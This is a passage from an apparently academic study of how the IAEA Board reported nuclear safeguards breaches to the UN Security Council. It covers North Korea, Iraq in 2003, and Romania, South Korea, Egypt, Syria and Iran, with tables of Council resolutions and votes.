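American and North Korean diplomats then met in New York. On 11 June, one day before its withdrawal was to take effect, North Korea suspended it. It claimed a "special status", neither fully in nor fully out of the treaty, that let it choose which inspections to accept. It admitted inspectors only to its seven declared sites and did not give them full access there. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (1994), it argued that Washington had accepted this arrangement, because the chief American negotiator had described the inspections as keeping safeguards continuous. The Agency never recognised the special status,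 and the Board found further non-compliance in March 1994.

### The reactor core

The fuel in the five-megawatt reactor was a second source of evidence about the missing plutonium. By measuring selected fuel rods as they came out, and noting where each had sat in the core, inspectors could have worked out its history and checked whether North Korea had secretly replaced fuel in earlier years. The Agency proposed to do this when the operators next unloaded the reactor.

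North Korea refused. In May 1994 it unloaded the fuel so hastily and in such disorder that, in Fischer's judgement, historical analysis was no longer possible. In a statement on 30 May, the Council urged it to preserve the evidence but, to keep China's support, did not mention sanctions. The unloading also created a new danger. The American defence secretary, William Perry, said the spent fuel held enough plutonium for four or five bombs.

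On 10 June the Board reported North Korea to the Council again and suspended most of its technical assistance to the country. Three days later North Korea left the Agency, although its safeguards agreement remained in force.

### The sanctions draft and Carter's visit

The Clinton administration was by then asking for sanctions in two stages, as Dorn and Fulton (1997) describe in *Securing Compliance with Disarmament Treaties*. The first would have imposed an arms embargo, stopped UN aid and cut the size of North Korea's missions abroad. The second would have banned financial transactions, including the money that Koreans in Japan sent to relatives in the North, by some estimates $600 million to $1.6 billion a year. Neither stage included a full trade embargo.

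Russia backed Council sanctions, as did Japan and South Korea, with some private misgivings. China did not, because it traded heavily with North Korea and feared that a collapse there would send refugees across their shared border. Dorn and Fulton thought a Chinese veto quite possible. The United States said it would impose sanctions alone or with its allies if the Council refused.

In mid-June 1994 the former American president Jimmy Carter met North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, in Pyongyang. He came back with an offer to halt the plutonium programme and let the inspectors stay, in return for diplomatic recognition, a promise that the United States would not attack, and help with nuclear power. His announcement surprised the administration, which agreed to talks and dropped the sanctions draft, so nobody found out how China would have voted. Kim died on 8 July, the day the talks were due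 to begin. The talks resumed in Geneva in August, and the two governments signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October.

### What the Agreed Framework postponed

The negotiators tied each North Korean step to progress on two new light-water power reactors, which are harder to use for weapons than the ones North Korea was building.

| Stage | North Korea | United States and partners |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Freezes its own reactors and the reprocessing plant under IAEA monitoring; stores the spent fuel without reprocessing it; stays in the NPT | Arrange up to 500,000 tons of heavy oil a year; ease trade barriers; promise not to use nuclear weapons against it |
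| When a significant part of the new reactors is complete | Comes into full compliance with safeguards, including any steps the IAEA needs to check the 1992 declaration | Deliver the key nuclear components only after this |
| When the reactors are finished (target 2003) | Completes the dismantling of the frozen plants | Hand over two 1,000-megawatt reactors, costing about $4 billion |

The Framework left inspection of the two waste sites to its middle stage, and observers expected that inspection to be at least five to seven years away. The breach that the Board had referred to the Council would therefore continue with American consent, and soon with the Council's. On 4 November the Council's president called the Framework a "positive step" and asked the Agency to monitor the freeze.

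Blix spoke well of the deal in public. The Belfer Center study records that Mohamed ElBaradei, then one of his senior staff, complained that it put North Korea in "an automatic state of noncompliance". He was right about the law, but the deal was reasonable given Washington's priorities. The plutonium that North Korea might already have mattered less to Washington than the much larger amount it would soon be able to make.

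Critics in the United States objected that North Korea was receiving reactors and oil for stopping activities it should never have started, and that other governments would notice. Fischer observed that none of the critics could offer a credible alternative.

### The second referral, in 2003

The freeze held for eight years, but the new reactors ran far behind schedule and the special inspection never took place. In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, which would give it another way to make a bomb. North Korea denied making the admission. The United States and its partners stopped the oil deliveries, and in December North Korea removed the Agency's seals and cameras and expelled its inspectors.

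On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its three months' notice in 1993. Lawyers and governments have disputed this ever since, but the argument shows that the suspension of North Korea's withdrawal in June 1993 had settled little.

The Board referred the case to the Council again on 12 February 2003. ElBaradei, by then Director General, said that North Korea's "chronic non-compliance" had left the Agency with little choice, according to PBS NewsHour's *IAEA Sends North Korea Nuclear Issue to U.N. Security Council* (2003). The Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on North Korea, February 12* (2003) records a vote of 31 to none, with Cuba and Russia abstaining. China, which had voted against the first referral, did not oppose this one.

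The Council did less than it had in 1993. Its members discussed the case in April 2003 and expressed concern, but adopted nothing. China preferred to host negotiations, and the talks, which began in August, included the two Koreas, China, Japan, Russia and the United States. In July 2006, more than three years after the referral, the Council passed its first resolution on North Korea since Resolution 825, in response to missile launches. It imposed broad sanctions only that October, after North Korea tested a nuclear device.

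### Failed referral or useful threat?

The referral failed to achieve what the Board had asked for. The Agency never inspected the two waste sites and never established how much plutonium North Korea had separated before 1992. The Council did not order North Korea to do anything until the country was close to testing a bomb.

Dorn and Fulton argued for the other view while the Framework was still working. They pointed out that the breakthrough came just when the United States was seriously pursuing sanctions in the Council, and concluded that incentives work best when backed by a threat. The Framework's benefits were large. On Fischer's figures, the 50-megawatt reactor alone could have made plutonium for at least 35 warheads between 1995 and 2002 if North Korea had finished it on time, but North Korea never finished it. The spent fuel that had alarmed Perry also stayed in storage, monitored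 by the Agency, until the Framework collapsed.

It is harder to credit the Council with any of this. The threat came largely from the United States, which had promised to act without the UN if necessary and was sending Patriot missiles to South Korea while China obstructed a resolution. The referral did help by turning an American accusation into the finding of an international body, which made it awkward for Russia or Japan to stay out. But North Korea had told Blix in May 1992, nearly a year before the Board's referral, that it might give up part of its programme in exchange for foreign nuclear assistance. The offer of reactors may therefore have mattered more than the fear of sanctions.

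The 2003 referral gives some support to that view. It passed with more votes than the first and none against, but neither the United States nor anyone else was offering reactors or pushing a draft sanctions resolution, and North Korea went back to separating plutonium. The comparison is imperfect, because by 2003 North Korea had declared itself outside the treaty and the United States was about to invade Iraq.

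## The IAEA's findings on Iraq and the 2003 war

By the autumn of 2002, nobody had inspected Iraq under the Security Council's orders for almost four years. In December 1999 the Council had replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by Hans Blix, formerly of the IAEA. UNMOVIC took over UNSCOM's responsibilities, while the IAEA remained responsible for nuclear inspections. Iraq refused to let either body start work until September 2002, when it agreed under the threat of an American attack.

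### Resolution 1441

The Council unanimously adopted resolution 1441 under Chapter VII on 8 November 2002. It decided that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" of earlier resolutions, and offered Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply (United Nations, *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations*, 2002). Iraq had 30 days to declare all its weapons programmes. The inspectors had 45 days to restart work and were to report 60 days after that.

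Several of the inspectors' new powers countered tactics Iraq had used in the 1990s. They could freeze all movement around a site, take documents out of the country without a search, and enter presidential compounds on the same terms as any other site. They could also question scientists in private, inside Iraq or abroad.

The finding of material breach mattered because the 1991 ceasefire depended on Iraq's acceptance of the disarmament terms. In 1990 the Council had authorised states to use "all necessary means" against Iraq, and the preamble to resolution 1441 recalled both this authorisation and the ceasefire condition. A government could therefore argue that a serious breach ended the ceasefire and revived the authority to use force, as Britain later did.

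The Council also reminded Iraq that it had repeatedly warned of "serious consequences", without defining them. Singapore's delegate said that the success or failure of inspections might decide between peace and war. ASIL's *Security Council Resolution 1441 on Iraq's Final Opportunity to Comply* explains that paragraph 4 treated false declarations and a failure to cooperate as a further material breach, which would be reported to the Council "for assessment". Paragraph 12 then committed the Council to meet and "consider the situation". Neither paragraph settled whether a member needed a second resolution before attacking Iraq.

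The American ambassador, John Negroponte, told the Council that the resolution contained no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity" in the use of force. He added that if the Council failed to act decisively, the resolution would not stop a member from defending itself or enforcing earlier resolutions. The British ambassador promised that the Council would discuss any further breach. Mexico's ambassador said that force required the Council's prior and explicit authorisation. Syria voted in favour after receiving assurances that nobody would use the resolution as a pretext for a strike. The vote was unanimous partly because each government could interpret the text in its own way.

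### The inspectors return

The first inspectors arrived on 27 November 2002. By 7 March 2003 the IAEA had made 218 inspections at 141 sites, including 21 it had not inspected before. Its staff sampled air, water and vegetation, and in three weeks drove radiation detectors about 2,000 kilometres around army camps, factories and residential areas. UNMOVIC had made more than 550 inspections by the end of February, according to a summary of its report published on the New Zealand news site Scoop.

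Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General, gave the Council his first findings on 27 January, in a statement the IAEA published as *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. He gave an update on 7 March, which the IAEA also published. In January he reported that Iraq had opened every site without delay, including presidential compounds and private homes. Iraqi scientists were less forthcoming. The first three people the Agency asked to interview alone refused, and later interviewees insisted on recording the conversation and keeping the tape. The Agency managed its first two interviews with no escort and no tape in the last days before 7 March.

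### The aluminium tubes

Iraq had tried to buy more than 100,000 high-strength aluminium tubes. The nuclear analyst David Albright (2003) recounts that President George W. Bush and his senior officials described them as key parts for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. They presented the attempted purchase as evidence that Iraq had restarted its bomb programme. Iraq said it wanted the 81-millimetre-wide tubes to make copies of a conventional rocket.

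The Agency's inspectors visited the places where Iraq made and stored the rockets, took samples of the tubes, questioned staff and read the procurement contracts. On 27 January ElBaradei told the Council that the tubes appeared to be consistent with Iraq's explanation and would not be suitable for centrifuges unless modified. He also pointed out that resolution 687 prohibited Iraq from trying to acquire them.

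The Agency still had to explain why Iraq had asked for tubes with such tight tolerances, meaning very small permitted errors in the dimensions, and had changed them several times. It brought in international experts on centrifuge manufacturing, and Iraq handed over design papers, samples and the minutes of committee meetings. The experts used these to work out where the specification came from. Iraqi engineers had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets. Their first copies worked badly, the project stalled for long periods, and each committee that reviewed it changed the tolerances again.

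On 7 March ElBaradei reported that the tubes were probably unrelated to centrifuges, and that Iraq was highly unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them in one. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, disputed this at the same session, the UN Security Council's *4714th meeting* (2003). He said that a European country where Iraq had shopped for tubes had found the tolerances at least 50 per cent tighter than usual for rocket casings, and that its experts saw no justification for such tolerances in an unguided rocket. This was a fair reason to ask questions, but Powell was inferring the tubes' purpose from their specification, and the Agency had documents explaining how Iraq had arrived at that specification.

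### The Niger documents

Several governments gave the Agency documents that pointed to a deal for Niger to sell uranium to Iraq between 1999 and 2001. In January, ElBaradei could only tell the Council that Iraq denied trying to import uranium and that he would welcome more information.

Agency staff then compared the format, contents and signatures of the documents with those of genuine correspondence from Niger's government. They also questioned both governments. Iraq thought the story might have started with a visit by one of its officials to Niger and other African countries in February 1999. On 7 March ElBaradei, with the agreement of outside experts, told the Council that the documents were "not authentic" and that the allegations based on them were unfounded.

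ElBaradei reported that the IAEA had no indication that Iraq had tried to import uranium since 1990. Showing that some documents were forged did not prove that Iraq had never sought uranium elsewhere, and he promised to follow up any new evidence.

### Magnets and rebuilt sites

Some centrifuges spin on magnetic bearings, so reports that Iraq was buying strong permanent magnets, or a plant to make them, also caused alarm. In January ElBaradei said only that work on the magnets was progressing. By March his experts had studied drawings and samples of the twelve magnet designs Iraq had declared, and found that none would have worked directly in a centrifuge bearing. Iraq had used the magnets it bought earlier in missile guidance systems, industrial machinery, electricity meters and field telephones.

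The magnet plant was harder to dismiss. Iraq had signed a contract for a production line in June 2001. The supplier had not delivered it, Iraqi staff said the contract would lapse, and the experts thought making magnets in Iraq made economic sense. But they believed Iraq probably had the skill to make magnets for centrifuges. The Agency therefore planned to keep monitoring the equipment, and ElBaradei told the Council the Agency was still reviewing the matter.

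Satellite pictures had also raised suspicion by showing buildings at Iraqi sites that were new or altered since 1998. By 27 January, inspectors had visited every building identified in the pictures and found no forbidden nuclear work. ElBaradei repeated this finding in March. He added that industry at most sites had deteriorated badly during the four years without inspections, because Iraq had lost foreign support and skilled workers and had not maintained its more sophisticated equipment.

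In January, ElBaradei reported that he had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and asked for a few more months of inspections, which he called "a valuable investment in peace". In March he went further, reporting "no evidence or plausible indication" of one, but he did not claim certainty. Iraq had removed some HMX, a high explosive usable in nuclear bombs, from the stock the Agency had sealed, and said it had supplied this to cement plants for mining. The Agency had little hope of tracing explosive that Iraq had already used.

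### Why Washington and London rejected the findings

On 16 March Dick Cheney, the American vice-president, said that ElBaradei "frankly is wrong". He argued in NBC News' *Interview with Vice-President Dick Cheney* (2003) that the Agency had consistently underestimated or missed what Iraq was doing. Powell had made a milder version of this argument to the Council on 7 March, recalling that in 1991 the Agency had been days away from concluding that Iraq had no nuclear programme.

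The Agency had missed the programme before 1991, when its inspectors saw only what Iraq declared. But in 2003 they could go anywhere and had a large archive from their work in the 1990s. Cheney also recalled that when he was defence secretary, before the 1991 war, he was told that Iraq was eight to ten years from a bomb, and it turned out to be one or two. Washington had made much the same mistake as the Agency, yet in 2003 Cheney cited the CIA's view as a reason to disbelieve ElBaradei.

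Powell mainly argued to the Council that the question was whether Iraq had decided to disarm, which more inspectors and more time could not answer. This argument did not depend on the nuclear evidence. South Africa had done everything possible to help inspectors when it gave up its weapons, whereas Iraq made concessions only under threat. Powell refused to let Iraq shift the burden of proof onto the inspectors. Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, pointed out that none of the ministers present had claimed that Iraq was complying fully. He said Iraq had declared 131 missile engines but imported 380, and had intimidated scientists before their interviews.

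This case was strong on missiles and on chemical and biological weapons. UNMOVIC had compiled 167 pages of unresolved questions, and Blix told the Council that Iraq's recent steps did not amount to the immediate cooperation the Council had demanded. The case was weaker on nuclear weapons. Even Spain's foreign minister, whose country was sponsoring a draft resolution with the United States and Britain, accepted that inspectors might get results on nuclear material and missiles without Iraq's willing help.

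No inspector could have satisfied Cheney, who said that even if Saddam Hussein gave up everything, Saddam would start again as soon as the world stopped watching. The only acceptable outcome Cheney could think of was for Saddam to disarm completely and leave the country.

### The argument for more time

The governments that wanted to continue inspections could also argue that pressure on Iraq was working. By 7 March, Iraq had destroyed 34 of its Al Samoud 2 missiles, whose range exceeded the Council's limit. Blix estimated that the main remaining tasks would take months, rather than weeks or years. Germany's foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, asked why the Council should abandon an approach that was producing results.

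France's foreign minister, Dominique de Villepin, proposed that the inspectors rank the remaining tasks, report every three weeks and work to a shorter timetable than the 120 days set by an earlier resolution. He warned that France, as a permanent member, would not allow a resolution authorising the automatic use of force. Russia and China saw no need for a new resolution. Chile thought Iraq's cooperation inadequate but wanted rigorous inspections with a deadline.

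Straw identified the weakness in these proposals. The pressure that everyone welcomed came largely from more than 200,000 American and British troops, and he doubted that inspections without a firm end date would disarm Iraq. France could not make Washington and London keep their troops waiting for a longer timetable. On 16 March, President Jacques Chirac suggested that he might accept a deadline of 30 or 60 days. When asked, Cheney agreed that this was a non-starter.

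The three sponsors never put their draft to a vote. France had threatened a veto, and the sponsors also lacked a majority. The text that CBS News published would have had the Council note that Iraq's declaration contained false statements and omissions, one of the elements of a further breach under resolution 1441.

On 17 March ElBaradei told the IAEA's Board that the American government had advised him late the day before to pull his inspectors out of Baghdad. In *A Peaceful Path to Disarmament?*, Blix (2003) presented the Council on 19 March with a draft programme for inspections that he could no longer carry out. The invasion began the next day.

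### What the later inquiries found

After the invasion, ElBaradei asked to send his inspectors back. He argued that only the Agency had the legal power to verify Iraq's nuclear status (UN News, *IAEA should return to Iraq as soon as possible, Security Council told*). The United States gave the search to its own Iraq Survey Group instead.

The Iraq Survey Group largely confirmed what the Agency had told the Council. According to the Arms Control Association, the group's head, Charles Duelfer, reported in 2004 that it had found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart the nuclear programme after 1991. The group also judged that Iraq had done no work on nuclear weapon design since that year. It found no attempt to buy uranium abroad, and learned that Iraq had turned down a private offer to help it get some from the Congo. Duelfer rejected the claim that the aluminium tubes showed a revived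 nuclear programme.

Cheney conceded in September 2003 that he had been wrong to say that Iraq had reconstituted its nuclear weapons, the Los Angeles Times (2003) reported. His fear about the future had more basis. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam still aspired to a nuclear capability and wanted to rebuild some of his banned weapons once sanctions ended. But sanctions were still in force, and Duelfer said that Iraq's ability to make a nuclear weapon was decaying under them.

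American inquiries concluded that the intelligence agencies had misjudged the tubes, and criticised how they reached their assessments and explained them to policymakers. The inquiries were more forgiving of the original suspicion, because Saddam had behaved as if he had something to hide and only a handful of advisers knew of some of his decisions to halt nuclear work. His secrecy better excuses the estimates of 2002 than the certainty of March 2003, because by then the IAEA had tested the main claims in Iraq.

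Sir John Chilcot, who led the official British inquiry, reported in July 2016. According to The Independent's *Chilcot report*, he found "no imminent threat" from Saddam in March 2003 and found that the government had presented its claims about Iraqi weapons with unjustified certainty. Most Security Council members remained unconvinced that peaceful options had run out. Chilcot concluded that Britain had undermined the Council's authority by going to war without majority support there, The Press and Journal reported.

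Chilcot did not rule on whether the war was legal, which he said only a properly constituted and internationally recognised court could decide. No such court has done so. He did call how the government settled its legal case "far from satisfactory". According to The Irish Times' *Chilcot report into Iraq war reveals litany of bloody failures*, the legal advice was that, on balance, Britain had a secure basis for war without another resolution. That advice depended on further Iraqi breaches, which the prime minister, Tony Blair, confirmed within a day, though Chilcot could not clearly establish on what basis. Under resolution 1441, the Security Council was to assess such breaches, but Blair made the judgement himself.

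An IAEA report that found no evidence of a nuclear weapons program could not have cleared Iraq on its own, because questions about chemical and biological weapons were still unresolved. Yet nothing in the UN Charter or resolution 1441 obliged the United States or Britain to accept the IAEA's findings even on nuclear matters. Either country could have vetoed a resolution endorsing those findings or one condemning the invasion. The IAEA's dependence on the Council therefore limited its power to clear a state as well as to have one punished.

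## Whom the Board reported, and how the Council sanctioned Iran, 1992 to 2011

Few governments on the IAEA's Board disputed that Iraq and North Korea had broken their safeguards agreements, but the Board had more discretion in other cases. By 2011 it had reported six states to the Security Council for non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. It had also received reports of undeclared nuclear work in South Korea and Egypt, but sent neither case to the Council.

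South Korea is an American ally and Egypt receives a great deal of American aid, so the Board's leniency towards them looked like favouritism. Iran cited the inconsistency in its own defence.

| State | Main breach | Non-compliance found? | Reported to the Council? | Board vote | Council's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania, 1992 | Secret separation of about 100 milligrams of plutonium | Yes, in a statement by the chair | Yes, "for information purposes" | None | None |
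| South Korea, 2004 | Undeclared enrichment and plutonium experiments | No | No | None | None |
| Egypt, 2005 | Undeclared uranium, thorium and irradiation experiments | No | No | None | None |
| Syria, 2011 | Undeclared reactor, bombed in 2007 | Yes | Yes | 17 for, 6 against, 11 abstaining | A closed briefing, no decision |

### A report that Romania wanted

In April 1992 Romania's new government discovered that a research institute at Piteşti had secretly separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1985, under the communist dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu. The government asked the Agency for a special inspection, and inspectors confirmed the discovery in early May. *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay 2015) reports that Hans Blix told the Board that safeguards were never designed to detect such small amounts, but that this did not excuse a state from keeping its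 agreement.

The Board's chair thanked Romania's new government, declared the breach corrected and asked Blix to report it to the Council "for information purposes". That wording did not call for action, and the Council took none. Mohamed ElBaradei, then one of Blix's advisers, later wrote that the Romanians had wanted to discredit Ceauşescu further. The Board used the same wording for Libya in 2004, after Libya gave up a secret weapons programme.

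The Romanian case showed that the Board could report a breach without asking for punishment, so when the Board considered South Korea's case, it had an option besides seeking sanctions or not reporting the breach.

### South Korea and Egypt

South Korea found its own breach in June 2004 while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. Scientists at a state research institute had enriched uranium with lasers and separated a little plutonium without telling the Agency. The government said it had neither known of the experiments nor authorised them, though the inspectors reported that some South Korean authorities had at first taken steps that looked like concealment.

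The Director General called the failures "a matter of serious concern", and the Board agreed on 26 November. It adopted no resolution but endorsed its chairman's summary, which welcomed South Korea's cooperation and noted that the quantities were not significant.

The Board treated Egypt the same way early the next year. Egypt had failed to declare 67 kilograms of imported uranium tetrafluoride, a compound used in making uranium metal and enrichment feed. It had also failed to declare 3 kilograms of uranium metal, 9.5 kilograms of thorium compounds and some fuel rods enriched to 10 percent. Between 1990 and 2003 its scientists had irradiated uranium and thorium and dissolved them in undeclared laboratories, a way to produce and extract material usable in a bomb. Egypt said it had not understood its obligations for small research quantities. The Board did not publish the report on Egypt, though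 it had published the one on South Korea.

Pierre Goldschmidt, who had run the Agency's safeguards department, argued that South Korea and Egypt were both clearly in non-compliance. His *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009) gave two political reasons for the Board's leniency towards South Korea: the Board had not yet found Iran in non-compliance, though Iran's violations were much worse, and South Korea was taking part in the talks on North Korea's nuclear programme. Egypt then benefited from the South Korean precedent and from the Board's wish not to group it with Iran.

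Goldschmidt also questioned the argument based on Egypt's small quantities of material. Iran's undeclared experiments had used about 400 kilograms of uranium tetrafluoride and 30 kilograms of uranium metal, roughly six and ten times Egypt's amounts. These quantities were also small, but the Board did not consider them trivial.

### Were the differences political?

Peter Jenkins, Britain's governor on the Board at the time, defended the Board's record in an article for the Arms Control Association. He saw some common features in the cases the governors reported: work related to producing bomb material, material kept out of safeguards, deliberate concealment, and grounds to suspect that the state wanted the capacity to build weapons. The governors saw no such intent in South Korea, and the experiments there had stopped.

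Carlson adds that South Korea and Egypt both had poor training and weak regulators, which are innocent explanations for a failure to declare. Later inspections supported the Board's judgement of South Korea. In its safeguards report for 2007, the Agency concluded that all nuclear material there had remained in peaceful use.

But scale cannot explain why the Board reported Romania but not South Korea. South Korea had separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium, several times Romania's amount, and had also enriched uranium. Romania's new rulers wanted the report, whereas South Korea's government campaigned hard to avoid one. Jenkins himself conceded that it would have been helpful to find South Korea non-compliant and report it, because doing so would have set a low threshold for later cases. A report for information only would have done South Korea little harm.

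The charge of favouritism is therefore fair for the borderline cases, but it explains much less about Iran. Goldschmidt accepted that Iran's case was very different from those of South Korea and Egypt, where nothing pointed to military involvement or a policy of concealment. France, Germany and Britain, which delayed a finding against Iran for two years, were not its allies.

### Syria's missing reactor

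In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria. American officials later described it as a nearly finished reactor built with North Korean help. When the Agency asked for access, Syria levelled and landscaped the ground at other suspected locations and removed large containers. It let inspectors visit the bombed site once but refused further access. On that visit the inspectors found particles of processed uranium.

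Goldschmidt thought the Board should have given Syria, in November 2008, 30 days to open up to inspectors, and then asked for a special inspection. The Agency never requested one. By June 2011 Yukiya Amano, who had succeeded ElBaradei as Director General, seemed to have abandoned the idea for good, according to Arms Control Wonk (2011).

Amano told the Board in May 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Hibbs (2011) explained in *Reporting to the Board of Governors* that the phrase came from the top of a new scale for rating evidence and meant that the safeguards department was highly confident. Some governors from non-aligned states took the phrase as an admission of doubt.

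Thirteen countries sponsored a resolution against Syria, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2011). The resolution based its finding against Syria on the reactor itself and on Syria's failure to submit the design. Code 3.1, part of the detailed arrangements attached to a safeguards agreement, requires a state to notify the Agency of a new facility as soon as it decides to build one. Hibbs (2011) reported in *The IAEA and Syria* that supporters argued the Agency's credibility was at stake after nearly four years of Syrian defiance.

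The resolution passed on 9 June with 17 votes in favour, from just under half of the Board's members. Naharnet's *IAEA Reports Syria to Security Council over Secret Reactor Claims* lists the six states that voted against it: Azerbaijan, China, Ecuador, Pakistan, Russia and Venezuela. Mongolia was absent.

Opponents had both substantive and political objections. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN* quotes a statement that the site "no longer exists and therefore poses no threat" to peace. That was true of the bombed building, but it did not settle whether Syria had fuel for the reactor or related plants elsewhere, which the Agency had been trying to find out. Russia and China were also angry about NATO's air campaign in Libya, which had begun that March under a Council resolution that both had allowed to pass.

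The UN Secretary-General sent the finding to the Council on 16 June. Council members heard a closed briefing in July and took no decision. Russia and China could each veto a resolution, and three of the states that had abstained in Vienna (Brazil, India and South Africa) also held Council seats.

### How Iran's hidden work came out

On 14 August 2002 an Iranian opposition group announced in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. Several governments had passed the Agency hints of undeclared work since the early 1990s, but this allegation was public and specific enough to act on. ElBaradei asked to visit that October, but Iran delayed the visit until February 2003.

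During the visit Iran admitted that Natanz was a uranium enrichment plant. The Arak plant was meant to make heavy water, which is used in a type of reactor that produces plutonium well suited to weapons. Inspectors also confirmed that Iran had imported uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, without declaring it.

Building Natanz in secret may not have been a breach, because Iran still used an older version of Code 3.1, which required it to submit a plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But failing to declare the uranium was a breach under either version.

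ElBaradei sent the Board his first written report on 6 June 2003, listing Iran's failures to declare material and facilities. The United States wanted an immediate finding of non-compliance. ElBaradei replied that the Agency's verification was still in progress.

John Bolton, the State Department's senior arms control official, later wrote in his memoirs that he had little confidence in the Council, but that a referral would let Washington "check the IAEA/UN box" before doing whatever else proved necessary. American forces had invaded Iraq less than three months before the first report, so governments that feared a repeat had good reason to hesitate over a referral, whatever they thought of the evidence.

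### The European delay

France, Germany and Britain, known as the E3, offered Iran a way to avoid the Council. On 21 October 2003, Iran agreed with their foreign ministers in Tehran to suspend enrichment, cooperate with the Agency and accept the Additional Protocol. In return, the ministers said the Board should be able to resolve the matter. On 10 November, ElBaradei issued a report describing Iran's concealment and its "breaches". The same day, Iran confirmed to the Agency that it would carry out its side of the deal. Goldschmidt considers this the main reason the Board did not refer Iran to the Council that month.

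The suspension was hard to maintain. By March 2004 the Western governments on the Board disagreed, and the E3 wanted milder language than the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan did. When the Board criticised Iran's cooperation in June, Iran resumed making and testing centrifuges.

The Paris Agreement of November 2004 defined the suspension more carefully, but Iran accepted it only on condition that the E3 not support a referral. ElBaradei sent the Board no written report on Iran for the first half of 2005, apparently to give the agreement time. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad won Iran's presidential election in June, and in August Iran resumed converting uranium into the gas that centrifuges need.

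Jenkins defends the delay as a deliberate choice that almost every Board member supported. The delay had a benefit, since Iran enriched no uranium at Natanz while the suspension lasted. But Iran's chief negotiator, Hassan Rouhani, later said that the country had gone on equipping its conversion plant at Isfahan during the talks.

### The finding and the referral

At the Board's meeting in September 2005, the E3 gave up and proposed reporting Iran to the Council. The American ambassador, Gregory Schulte, argued that the Statute required a report, according to Scoop's *U.S. Believes It Is Time To Report Iran to Security Council*. Russia and China wanted the case to stay in Vienna, so the E3 dropped the immediate referral but kept the finding of noncompliance.

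The Board adopted the finding on 24 September by 22 votes to one. Venezuela voted against, and 12 members, including Russia and China, abstained. Jenkins thought more members would have supported it if Iran had not begun to repair its breaches, and if ElBaradei had not privately argued against it. Findlay doubts that ElBaradei made much difference, because Iran's diplomacy and the solidarity of the non-aligned states probably mattered more.

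The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) shows that the Board based its 2005 finding on breaches that ElBaradei had reported in November 2003 and later said Iran had corrected. The Board could have made the same finding almost two years earlier. It acted in 2005 because Iran had broken its deal with the E3, although that deal was voluntary and not part of Iran's safeguards agreement.

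Iran later claimed that its referral had no legal basis because the inspectors had never reported "non-compliance". The Agency had used the word "breach", and Goldschmidt, like the Agency's lawyers, saw no difference between the two terms. The Agency had also used "breach" in Libya's case, which the Board reported to the Council.

In January 2006 Iran announced that it would resume work on centrifuges at Natanz. At the end of the month Russia and China agreed to a referral, provided that the Council waited until March to act. The Board referred Iran on 4 February by 27 votes to three (Cuba, Syria and Venezuela), with Algeria, Belarus, Indonesia, Libya and South Africa abstaining. The referral left the Agency with less access than before, because two days later Iran said it would stop applying the Additional Protocol, which had given inspectors much of their new information.

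### Six resolutions

The Council began with a statement by its president on 29 March that was not legally binding. It then adopted six resolutions, which lapsed in 2016 under the nuclear deal with Iran and took effect again in 2025. The table lists kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to below 5 percent, the level used in power reactors. These amounts and the centrifuge numbers are rounded from the Agency's inspections nearest to each date.

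| Resolution and vote | New measures | Dropped or softened for Russia and China | Iran's enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1696, 31 July 2006: 14 to 1 (Qatar against) | Order to suspend enrichment and reprocessing by 31 August; no sanctions | A general reference to Chapter VII, cut back to Article 40; sanctions to need a further decision | 164 centrifuges in one linked group; test quantities |
| 1737, 23 December 2006: 15 to 0 | Ban on supplying sensitive nuclear and missile goods; asset freezes on 22 people and organisations; a sanctions committee | A binding travel ban; the Bushehr power reactor exempted | 328 centrifuges; test quantities |
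| 1747, 24 March 2007: 15 to 0 | Ban on Iranian arms exports; 28 more names, including Bank Sepah | A travel ban and limits on export credits; heavy-arms sales to Iran subject only to a call for restraint | About 1,000 centrifuges installed; no significant stock |
| 1803, 3 March 2008: 14 to 0 (Indonesia abstaining) | Travel ban on five people; 25 more names; wider ban on goods with nuclear uses | Action against two large banks, reduced to a call for vigilance | About 3,000 centrifuges; under 100 kg |
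| 1835, 27 September 2008: 15 to 0 | None; repeated earlier demands | All new sanctions | About 3,800 centrifuges; 480 kg |
| 1929, 9 June 2010: 12 to 2 (Brazil and Turkey against, Lebanon abstaining) | Ban on selling Iran most heavy weapons; ban on work on nuclear-capable missiles; 41 more names; a panel of experts | A full arms embargo; binding measures against the central bank and the oil and gas industry | About 8,500 centrifuges installed, 3,900 of them enriching; 2,400 kg |

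Resolution 1696 changed Iran's legal position even though it imposed no sanctions. Iran's earlier suspension of enrichment had been voluntary. The Council made suspension mandatory by invoking Article 40 of the UN Charter, which covers provisional measures. For the four resolutions that imposed sanctions, it invoked Article 41, which covers measures short of force. Under Article 103, obligations under the Charter prevail over those in any other treaty, so Iran could not refuse by citing its NPT right to peaceful enrichment.

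No permanent member voted against or abstained on any of the six resolutions. Russia and China bargained with the threat of a veto, and the provisions they had removed reflected their economic interests. Russia was building the Bushehr reactor and selling Iran weapons, while China bought Iranian oil. In 2008, after its war with Georgia had damaged relations with Washington, Russia refused new sanctions, so resolution 1835 contained none.

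Brazil and Turkey, both elected members of the Council, cast the two votes against resolution 1929. They had just persuaded Iran to send 1,200 kilograms of its enriched uranium abroad in exchange for reactor fuel. The United States and its partners considered the deal inadequate, because Iran's stock had roughly doubled since they first suggested such a swap in 2009, and Iran meant to keep enriching.

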